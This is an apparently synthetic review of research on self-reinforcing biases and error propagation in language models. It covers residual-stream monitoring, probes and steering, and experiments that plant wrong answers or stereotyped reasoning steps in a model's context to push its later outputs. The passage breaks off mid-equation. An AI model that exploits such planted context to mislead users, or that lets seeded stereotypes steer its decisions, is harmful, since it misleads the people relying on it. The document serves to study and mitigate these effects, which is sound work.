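# Detecting and correcting self-reinforcing biases inside large language models

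## What a self-reinforcing internal bias is

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece from all the text before it, including its own earlier words, so a mistaken or slanted statement early in an answer can affect the rest. A bias is self-reinforcing when its effect on one step makes the same bias more likely or stronger at a later step. It is internal to the extent that it is present in the numbers the model computes between input and output, sometimes before it shows in any word of the answer. Researchers study those numbers in the hope of finding and correcting such a bias before the model issues a decision that somebody acts on.

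In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). A 52-year-old woman arrives with a tight chest and shortness of breath, and mentions a dreadful week at work. The model reads the nurse's opening notes and writes that this is probably a panic attack, provisional level 4. Her measurements then show a pulse of 124 and an oxygen saturation of 90%, where a healthy adult would usually have 95% or more. The model writes that panic explains the pulse and that a loose sensor may explain the oxygen reading, and its final answer is level 4. If it had received the same measurements without first writing its own guess, it would have raised the possibility of a blood clot in the lung and answered level 2.

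### How a transformer feeds on its own output

Nearly every current assistant of this kind runs on a transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model from Google). No layer overwrites it. Each one computes an adjustment and adds it on, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps:

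$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the numbers at one layer for one token are that token's activation. (The equations leave out a rescaling between steps.)

Attn stands for attention, the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. For each token, attention computes weights for that token and every earlier one, then adds in their contents in proportion to those weights. When the model processes the word "oxygen", attention can bring in information from the residual stream at the word "panic" forty tokens earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms what attention has gathered, working on each token separately. The residual stream is the only channel between the parts of a transformer across layers and positions,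 as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition. Any influence of the early guess on the later judgement must therefore pass through the residual stream, where a monitor can look for it.

After the last layer the model turns the residual stream at the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Many models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer. For a prompt $x$, reasoning steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a final answer $a$, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, write the whole run as a product:

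$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n,a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot P(a \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

From the second step on, the model conditions on its own earlier steps as well as the patient's facts. Chat systems mark which words came from the user and which from the model, but nothing in the arithmetic makes the model give its own guess less weight than a measurement.

Writing the guess down also leaves out how uncertain the model was. Suppose the model gave "panic" a probability of 55% and "clot" 30%. If it writes "panic", the text that goes back in contains that word but neither probability. Traces of "clot" may survive in the activations at earlier tokens, where attention can still reach them, so the information is not necessarily all lost. Also, each layer can draw only on the layers below it, so a conclusion that forms near the top can reach the bottom layers only as a written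 token.

### Bias, plain error and the biased state

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in a decision caused by some attribute of the input, and distinguishes it from unfairness. Whether the attribute is an improper basis for the decision depends on the task, and the paper leaves that question to a later audit. For a monitor, a bias is a systematic shift caused by a feature that should not affect the decision. Measurement can establish the shift, but in medical triage, someone who knows medicine has to judge whether the feature should count. A patient's sex, for example, changes the odds of some diseases, so a model that ignored it in every case would do triage worse.

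Sometimes it is easy to tell that a model is biased. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compares the diagnoses models give when the same clinical facts are written in different voices. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease when the voice was clinical, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when it had cultural markings. This is a bias because the patient's way of talking should not have decided between the two diagnoses.

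Bias differs from noise in being systematic. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, contrasts systematic distortion with random error, which may mislead on any one occasion but balances out on average. The usual test for bias therefore presents each case in two versions that differ only in the attribute, and counts the pairs in which the decision changes. If 60 of 1,000 pairs change, 30 in each direction, the model is merely inconsistent. If 50 change in one direction and 10 in the other, the attribute is shifting the model's decisions in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, to check whether such an imbalance could be due to chance.

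The wrong level 4 in the triage case could have more than one cause. Perhaps the model produced "panic" because the patient is a woman, and would have produced "heart" from the same notes about a man. That would be a social bias, which *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural power asymmetries.

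Another possibility is that the order of the facts caused the result, and the oxygen reading would have led to level 2 if it had come before the dreadful week at work. That would be a cognitive bias, which *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, defines as a systematic departure from a normative model of judgement. This bias is called anchoring, the pull of a first figure or hypothesis on later estimates. *CogBias* (2026) gives the example of a model estimating how common a disease is. The model's estimate is higher if it is first asked whether the figure is more or less than 80%.

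Models don't necessarily share every human bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports anchoring in the same direction as in humans for all seven models it covers, but an average effect in the opposite direction for framing, confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment. Because there were only five test items per bias, few of these results are statistically firm, though the anchoring result is.

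A model can also make a plain factual error. If training left it with the wrong threshold, so that it treats 90% oxygen as normal for everybody, the error doesn't come from an irrelevant feature of the patient. The descriptive definition therefore doesn't count it as a bias, though a statistician might still do so if the threshold always errs in one direction. Errors can also reinforce themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning and did not find it in models that reason at length first.

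Whatever its origin, the bias also appears in the model's activations. A biased state is an activation pattern that shifts a decision for a reason that should not affect it, whether or not the shift shows in the output. A later layer may cancel the shift before it reaches the answer, in which case an audit of answers alone would miss the bias.

A bias is self-reinforcing only if the model's own earlier output contributes to the bias in its later steps. A model can be biased at every step without this happening. If the patient's sex shifts the first guess, the reading of the pulse and the final level by the same amount each time, the bias persists but does not reinforce itself. Self-reinforcement can be tested by rerunning the case with the early guess deleted or made neutral and everything else unchanged. If the later steps are less biased, the early guess was contributing to their bias.

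Work on real triage shows why the test is needed. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly long portions of nurse–patient conversations and asked for an urgency level at five points. The level depended on the first four turns, where the patient states the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the models' agreement with the true level from then on, while deleting later turns changed almost nothing. Three expert clinicians who worked through 50 of the same conversations tended to wait for the later turns before committing to a level. The models' behavior closely resembles the invented case, but at each point they saw only the conversation, not the levels they had already given. They were anchoring on the patient's opening words, which can happen without a loop.

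*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) comes closer. It describes a model that held to a diagnosis of infection through all three rounds of a case and never identified the primary diagnosis, a relapsed blood disorder. This is consistent with a self-reinforcing loop, but proving one would require rerunning the case without the model's initial diagnosis of infection.

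### Growth across layers, model generations and steps

Writers use "amplification" for several processes that have little in common. One happens within a single pass through the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Gemma-3-12B. The two applications in each pair had the same credit-relevant facts, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. At each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the two groups' activation vectors at the final token. The length of this difference vector rose from near 0 to about 1,200 at the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 at the last. The two groups' approval rates were almost equal.

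The 1,200 figure needs careful interpretation because the difference was about 1% of the activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in step with everything else in the residual stream. A difference can grow as it passes through the layers, but this is not a loop, because layer 46 cannot alter what layer 24 has already computed for the same token.

When a bias grows from one generation of models to the next, it does so through a slow loop. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines whether social biases grow when developers repeatedly train models on model-written text. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) describe a loop that includes people, who adopt a model's biases and make decisions that reflect them. Those decisions then shape the data for the next model.

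A self-reinforcing internal bias is one that grows across the steps of a single conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed and only the text changes. In a hiring example from Feng and colleagues, a prompt asks a model to compare an "ambitious" man and a "supportive" woman for chief executive, and the experimenters force the model's reasoning to open with the claim that such roles require dominance. The model then argues that the man is naturally fitter to lead and that the woman would make a better secretary. Each sentence gives the next one more to build on, which Feng and colleagues call a self-reinforcing loop.

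Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studies a single step of self-reinforcement. He fixes a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measures how far that answer shifts its reply to a different question about chess. The two conversations he compares differ in one token, so the whole effect must start there. He calls this effect self-commitment. It occurs whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it may spread a bias but is not itself one. Because the experiment covers only one step, it shows that one answer influences another but not that the influence grows.

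Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation through a model explain why it chose one particular token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to trace.

### Where a monitor could read, and when a correction is in time

Researchers have three main tools for working on activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a lean towards "panic attack", from activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing, to change what it writes. Ablation removes one direction (a fixed vector along which some property varies) from the activations, or holds their component along that direction at its average value.

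In the triage case these tools could come into play at several moments.

| Moment | What a monitor could read | What a correction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has read the opening notes and written nothing | A lean towards "panic attack" at the last token of the notes | Keep the guess out of the text |
| The model has just written the guess | The words, and the activations at those tokens | Delete the words, or edit the activations before later tokens draw on them |
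| The oxygen reading is in and the model is interpreting it | Whether the lean shifts towards a clot or stays put | Force a second look, against a text that already argues for panic |
| The model is about to write the level | The lean towards 4 or towards 2 | Change the number or hold it back |
| The nurse has acted on level 4 | A record of the case | Nothing for this patient |

The earliest reading gives the longest lead time, the number of tokens or steps between a warning and the decision, but it may also raise unnecessary alarms. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which one open model answered a question where "drive" was right and "walk" was wrong. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language returned "walk" in 15 of 22 runs before the model had written any commitment, compared with 17% on neutral material. But it also returned "walk" in five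 of the six runs that ended in the right answer. The sample is tiny, but if the result held up, an alarm before the first guess would also go off for patients whom the model was about to sort correctly.

Once the guess is in the text, whether an edit can correct it depends on the layer as well as the timing. Armstrong finds that the effect of an answer is located at the answer's own token in the lower layers, and that later tokens begin to use it somewhere between 15% and 65% of the way up the layers, depending on the model. An edit at that token that acts only above that range is too late, even if it is made promptly, because the later tokens have already copied the guess from the layers below.

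Some corrections change the order in which a model receives information and questions, without altering its activations. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models that saw laboratory results early answered immediately in 75% of cases. When the same results came in later turns, the models answered more gradually and made fewer premature errors. Instructing them to wait did not reliably prevent early answers. A hospital could likewise give the triage model the pulse and oxygen readings before asking it for a triage level.

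If a correction changes the 4 to a 2 just before the model writes it, the nurse sees the right level below several sentences that argue for a panic attack, and has to choose which to believe.

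## How an early error or stereotype shapes later steps

Researchers can test whether an early mistake causes later ones by planting a mistake in text that the model supposedly wrote, letting the model continue, and comparing the result with a run on clean text. Without this comparison, errors at steps 3 and 7 might only mean that the problem was hard. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 plant mistakes. One plants stereotypes, and the other three mostly plant wrong answers and faulty steps, so most of what follows is about errors rather than biases. All the results here come from what models wrote, not from their activations.

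### Wrong totals in a long sum

Sinha and colleagues chose a task so simple that a model could fail only because the task was long. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole-number value between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to add their values to a running total. In one example, the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The second contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39. In the main tests, the model received one word per turn and had to reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning.

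The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But after 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes.

Some decline of this kind would happen without any loop. If a model gets each turn right with a fixed probability $p$, its chance of a perfect run of $t$ turns is $p^t$, and the share of perfect runs falls to $s$ after

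$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. With $p = 0.99$, half of all runs contain a mistake by turn 69. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates whatever total it wrote the turn before. A model that writes 60 instead of 57, and then correctly takes off 96 to reach −36, has made one error and not two. If errors only piled up, turn accuracy would stay level. In fact it fell as the turns went by.

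Accuracy may have fallen because the context grew longer, which often makes models do worse whatever it contains, or because of the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share were wrong. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers are responsible, because the length hasn't changed.

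Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a clean history, and it fell further as the researchers raised the error rate. This further drop is self-conditioning. The researchers plot these accuracies but don't list the values.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, so there is no obvious reason why greater size would fix the problem.

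Reasoning before each answer did fix the problem, at least in the Qwen3 models with a trained "thinking" mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training included reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Or it may be because the experiment removed the thinking of earlier turns from the history, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

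Asking ordinary models, in this case Gemma3, to think step by step did not stop them from losing accuracy as the error rate rose. This comparison is less controlled, though. Gemma3 stops writing out its reasoning if the earlier turns contain none, so the researchers had to generate flawed reasoning for the whole history and could not fully control the kind of flaw.

A further experiment removed earlier errors by limiting Gemma3-12B's context to its most recent turns. The model sustained the task for longer, and it did better the fewer turns the context included. Dropping earlier turns is harmless in this task because the model needs only the last total. In triage, dropping the nurse's opening notes would remove the record of chest pain as well as the model's own guess.

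It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning happens in practical work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks for agents (systems that carry out a task over many actions). They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Because the percentages come from reading annotations rather than from rerunning the tasks without the early mistake, they are only a rough guide to where the effect might occur.

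### The same wrong answer, repeated

The running total requires a new number every turn, so an old wrong answer is never the obvious choice for the next one. But people also ask chatbots the same question again, for instance when the first piece of code didn't work. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to the same question the model then had to answer. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is…"). In the other, the chat history showed the assistant giving it one or more times, while the user repeated the question without comment.

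They tested ten models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Sonnet 4.6 is the only one from 2026. The three commercial models answered 43 problems about the intersections and orientations of shapes, where the planted answer was normally the model's most common wrong answer. They also answered yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. For these claims, the planted answer was the opposite of the model's usual answer.

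| Model | Shape problems correct: nothing planted | After two assistant errors | After one user error | Usual stance reversed: nothing planted | After two opposite assistant answers | After one opposite user opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 1.8% | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 3.8% | 22.9% | 9.0% |

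On the shape problems, it made little difference on average who had made the mistake. Nam and colleagues report relative drops of 37% after the assistant's errors and 39% after the user's, or about 20 and 22 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 was much more robust than the other two models, particularly to its own supposed errors.

A coding test gave a similar result, with a drop of 36% after five failed attempts by the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion by the user. The researchers gave each model 50 problems it had already failed once, so the figures describe problems near the limit of each model's ability and can't be used to rank the models.

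The yes-or-no claims come closer to bias, because the planted answer is an opinion rather than a miscalculation. Models reversed their usual stance in 28% of responses when the chat history contained planted answers labelled as the assistant's, compared with 18% when the user expressed the view. The models had not given those earlier answers, which contradicted what they nearly always said, so the label was enough to influence them.

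Sonnet 4.6 was the steadiest model on the shape task but the most easily swayed on the opinion task. This may be partly because the opinion prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, while the shape prompt allowed up to 2,048 tokens of working. That would fit the finding that reasoning protected the Qwen3 models in the running-total task. But a controversial claim can't be checked by calculation, so a model that reasoned about it might still find arguments for the planted side.

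Three of the small open models were tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks with different numbers of errors planted in their history. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 58% with no errors, 48% after one assistant error and 38% after five. Gemma-2-2B fell from 41% to 24% and then 16%, and Qwen3-4B from 65% to 59% and then 49%. The first error accounted for about two-fifths to two-thirds of the total drop after five. A single user error lowered each model's score more than a single assistant error.

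Most of the new wrong answers matched the wrong option that had been planted. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, a model picking at random among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time. When Gemma-2-9B was wrong, it matched the planted option in 70% of cases after two repetitions, 90% after five and 99% after ten. All seven open models were above 75% after ten. The researchers chose the planted options at random, so the models were not already inclined to make these errors.

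A model that copies the wrong answer adds another copy to its context, and more copies make copying more likely, so the error could reinforce itself. The experiment provides only indirect evidence of this loop, because the researchers wrote all the earlier answers themselves.

Earlier answers pull the model toward them whether they are right or wrong. Nam and colleagues had the small models attempt 50 of the science questions 50 times each and measured the spread of answers as entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. Gemma-2-9B's entropy fell from 0.86 bits to 0.20 with five planted wrong answers, and to 0.16 with five planted right ones. Replies to open-ended questions also became less varied. On one set of real users' questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only about 8 when the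 chat history contained one of its own replies repeated five times.

### Why confidence is weak protection

Nam and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer protects it from being misled by wrong ones. They counted how often each model solved a problem in 50 unaided attempts, and compared this with how often it solved the same problem after seeing wrong answers. If confidence protected a model, it would keep solving the problems it had always solved, and the rank correlation between the two scores would be close to 1.

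After two assistant errors, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was between 0.23 and 0.47 for the seven open models, and after ten errors it was below 0.1 in the two Gemma models. For the other two commercial models, it was 0.52 (Sonnet 4.6) and 0.73 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) after two errors. Initial confidence is therefore informative in some models, but users can't rely on it to know that an answer is safe, since Gemini had the highest correlation and still lost 27 points on the same problems.

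A likely reason is that the text the model reads back contains the wrong answer, written out several times under the assistant's name, but not the model's confidence, such as the 55% behind the guess of a panic attack. The model's next answer depends on both these copies and whatever it can work out again from the question, and the results on repetition suggest that each added copy increases the influence of the wrong answer.

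### A stereotype at the start of the reasoning

Feng and colleagues inserted stereotypes, rather than arithmetic errors, into a model's reasoning. They took a step from unbiased reasoning, had a second model rewrite it so that its conclusion rested on a stereotype, and forced the tested model to begin its reasoning with the rewritten step. The tested model then continued freely to a final answer. The example of the two candidates for chief executive comes from this test.

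The tested models included Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. They answered questions from two benchmarks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. BBQ asks about people from different social groups, often without enough information to determine the answer, to test whether a model relies on a stereotype instead. CrowS-Pairs pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that goes against it.

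Planting a single biased step lowered accuracy in every model. The largest drop that Feng and colleagues cite is 11.6 points, on CrowS-Pairs. Without a planted step, the paper's four untrained models answered between 54% and 69% of that benchmark correctly, so a drop of this size removes roughly a fifth of their correct answers.

In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model's continuation contained a word such as "wait" or "but", which the researchers count as a sign that it had noticed a problem. Accuracy was low in these cases too, and the reasoning typically acknowledged the stereotype and then justified it. Such words are only a rough sign of doubt, since people and models also write "but" when nothing is wrong.

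The planted steps also gave the tested model a wrong conclusion along with the stereotype. The rewriting model was instructed to write a step that led to an incorrect and unfair conclusion, and to include a subtle logical flaw if the original step mentioned no social group. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the copying of wrong answers that Nam and colleagues observed, rather than from prejudice.

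The test also doesn't measure whether bias grows from one step to the next, because it compares only final answers with and without the biased step.

Feng and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on 1,000 BBQ questions without a forced opening, to see whether the same thing happens. The model got 89 questions wrong, and in 26 of those (29.2%) its reasoning included steps that relied on a stereotype. Of all its reasoning steps, 9.3% showed what the researchers call stereotype activation. They take this as confirmation that biased reasoning leads to wrong answers in normal use too.

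Stereotyped steps and wrong answers occurred together in 26 cases, but this doesn't establish that the steps caused the errors, because the model might have given the same answers anyway. If the 9.3% also covers the reasoning behind correct answers, it even suggests that the model did not follow most of the stereotyped steps it wrote. The 26 wrong answers make up 2.6% of the 1,000, so if all answers had about equally long reasoning, less than a third of the stereotyped steps could have come before wrong answers. The rest would have come before correct ones.

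### When the model ignores a corrupted step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model follows a bad step. They collected 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). In each answer, they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Some corruptions changed a number or an arithmetic sign. Others confidently asserted a wrong option, ruled out the right one, or added a misleading analogy.

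In almost three-quarters of the 21,238 continuations, a single bad step did not lead to a wrong answer. In 45.3%, the model continued with correct reasoning as though the bad step were not there, which Jia and Mu call bypass. In 26.9%, it pointed out the mistake and recovered (self-correction). In the remaining 27.8%, it ended with a wrong answer (error propagation).

The split depended heavily on the task.

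| Task set | Correct without interference | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Another language model assigned these labels, and how it separated bypass from self-correction depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four wordings, bypass made up between 4% and 89% of the continuations that did not propagate the error. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 without seeing the model's labels classified many of its self-corrections as bypass, so the true share of self-correction is probably below 26.9%.

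The propagation figures are more reliable. The two annotators agreed on whether the error had propagated in all 500 cases, and their judgments matched the published labels in 96% of them. The main exception is BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample from that set, people found propagation in 24% of cases, compared with 44% in the published labels. The 24% rate is still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

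### Difficulty and position

Jia and Mu attribute these differences to difficulty, meaning how often a given model gets that kind of question right. On an easy question, the model can apparently reach the answer from the question alone, and the written steps hardly matter. As questions approach the limit of its ability, the model relies more on what it has written, including the error.

The task sets differ in other ways, so the cleanest evidence comes from comparing subjects within one set. The 29 MMLU subjects in the experiment share the same four-option format and types of corruption, yet propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

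The researchers also tried to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of error. Changed numbers propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic, a harder set of sums from BIG-Bench Hard. Misleading sentences propagated in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. In a statistical model of all the data, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. The type still mattered on multistep arithmetic, where a wrong number was more than three times as likely to lead to a wrong answer as a misleading sentence, presumably because the later steps of a sum use the number but don't need the sentence.

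How wrong the number was made almost no difference. Adding 1 to it did about as much harm as more than doubling it.

Early errors propagated more often than late ones. A corruption a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated in 33.5% of cases, one at the halfway point in 27.4%, and one at three-quarters in 22.5%. This is partly because more steps remain after an early error. Propagation was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. In the triage example, the guess of a panic attack comes near the beginning, where by these figures a mistake is most likely to affect the final triage level.

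Other models had quite different rates. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker on all three task sets, propagated the error in 57% of cases overall and in 63% on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, did so in only 5% of cases on GSM8K, 3% on MMLU and 17% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its rates track task difficulty less closely, partly because Feng and colleagues kept only its longer answers.

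### Why the studies disagree

Feng and colleagues describe a model that can hardly recover from one biased step, while Jia and Mu describe one that usually recovers from a bad step. The measured effects are more similar than these descriptions suggest. An 11.6-point drop on CrowS-Pairs is a net loss of about a fifth of the correct answers, and on MMLU, Gemma-2-9B lost 22% of its originally correct answers. The impression that models can't recover comes largely from cases in which a model wrote "wait" or "but" and still got the answer wrong.

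Where the error occurs also matters. Feng and colleagues put the stereotype at the start of the reasoning, before the model had worked anything out. Jia and Mu corrupted a step in the explanation that the DeepSeek model writes after its thinking, when it had already worked through the problem once. This may be why the same model appears vulnerable in one study and robust in the other.

Errors led to more errors in the running-total task even though each turn was trivially easy. This may not contradict the role of difficulty, because the two experiments differed. Jia and Mu planted one bad step among good ones and let the model continue reasoning. Sinha and colleagues filled up to 100 turns with a chosen share of errors and, in the tests where the effect was clearest, allowed no reasoning. Those models also could not easily start again from scratch, because without written reasoning even the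 largest could not reliably add up more than six of the values in one turn.

Jia and Mu also started only with questions that the model had answered correctly, so it was always able to find a right answer. Many biased decisions don't have a right answer that the model can find. A model can redo a sum, and a triage model can check its first guess against an oxygen reading of 90%. A model choosing between two candidates for chief executive has no such check, so a stereotype might persist where a wrong number would be corrected. None of the four studies tests this by inserting a stereotype and an equally wrong but neutral claim into the same questions.

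## Mathematical models of the loop and a proposed damping rule

Whether a loop of errors settles down or runs away depends on how much earlier errors raise the chance of the next one. An invented model with two constants makes this precise. Suppose a language model works through a long series of similar steps, and its chance of getting the next one wrong is

$$p = p_0 + k f$$

Here $f$ is the share of earlier steps in the context that are wrong, $p_0$ is the chance of an error when none are wrong, and $k$ is the gain of the loop. With $k = 0.5$, an error is 50 percentage points more likely when every earlier step is wrong than when none are, and 10 points more likely when a fifth are wrong.

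### Gain and the long-run error rate

The share of errors stops changing when the chance of a new error equals the share already in the context, so that $p = f$. This gives a steady level of

$$f^* = \frac{p_0}{1-k}$$

With $p_0$ at 5%, a gain $k$ of 0.5 doubles the steady error rate to 10%, and a gain of 0.9 raises it to 50%. Small increases matter more at high gains, with 0.94 giving 83% and 0.95 giving 100%. At any higher gain, the model also ends up wrong at practically every step. Errors therefore reinforce themselves at lower gains too, but they level off below 100% unless $k$ reaches $1 - p_0$.

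This model is called a correlated Bernoulli process. González-Navarrete, Lambert and Vázquez-Guevara (2024) prove in *A complete characterization of a correlated Bernoulli process* that the share converges to the steady level. Convergence can be very slow, because the remaining gap after $n$ steps shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-k)}$, which follows from a formula in *Phase Transitions for Random Least Common Multiples with Memory* (2026). The table gives the expected share of errors for $p_0 = 5\%$, starting from an empty context.

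| Steps so far | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 13% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 27% |
| Long-run level | 10% | 50% |

A triage conversation of ten or twenty steps would end long before its share of errors got near the steady level of 50%, so the first step matters more than that level. At a gain of 0.9, runs that start with an error average 83% errors after 100 steps, while runs that start correctly average 17%. At a gain of 0.5, the figures are 20% and 9%. The difference is so large partly because the invented model uses only the share of errors in the context, which is 100% after a wrong first step. A real language model also has the question in its context and may react less to a single mistake.

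The straight line is another simplification. The chance of error might stay near 5% while mistakes are rare and jump to 90% once more than half the context is wrong. The error rate would then have two steady levels, near 5% and 90%, and a run of chance errors could move the model from the lower to the higher. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a similar split in a model of online recommendations. If the response to past clicks is less than proportional, the items' shares even out, but if it is more than proportional, one item eventually gets all the clicks.

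Researchers could estimate $k$ as the slope of the error rate against the share of planted errors in an experiment like the running-total test of Sinha and colleagues. However, a gain measured on arithmetic errors may not apply to a social bias.

### Drift that levelled off

In some conversations the carry-over from one turn to the next appears to be close to zero. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked models to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points, while later instructions pushed for a chattier style. At each of eight turns they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted a line to the change in this distance $D$:

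$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$$

Moving $D_t$ to the other side shows that $1 + b$ is the part of the drift that carries over to the next turn, much like $k$. Without reminders of the original instructions, $1 + b$ was −0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a turn with a lot of drift did not make the next turn worse.

Dongre and colleagues conclude that a restoring force pulls the model back towards a stable level, because $b$ was negative in every fit. But numbers drawn at random around a fixed average also give a $b$ of about −1, so the fits are stronger evidence that drift doesn't build up than that something corrects it. The fits also use very few turns. One of them, for the 8B model with reminders, has a $b$ of −2.44, which would make the drift swing more and more widely if taken literally.

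Reminding the models of their instructions lowered the estimated steady level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model, but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. In a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced the average distance from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%.

These experiments measure departures from instructions, which may behave differently from bias. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), for example, models repeatedly revised their own work. The largest Llama 2 model's bias towards its own output levelled off after the fifth round, but the bias of the two smaller Llama 2 models kept growing.

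### Carson's severity equation

A more ambitious model treats the bias itself as a quantity that changes as the language model reasons. In Carson (2025), *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, this quantity is severity, a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that stands for how biased or toxic the reasoning is at a given moment. Severity moves partly at random and partly with an average drift of

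$$\mu(x) = \alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma$$

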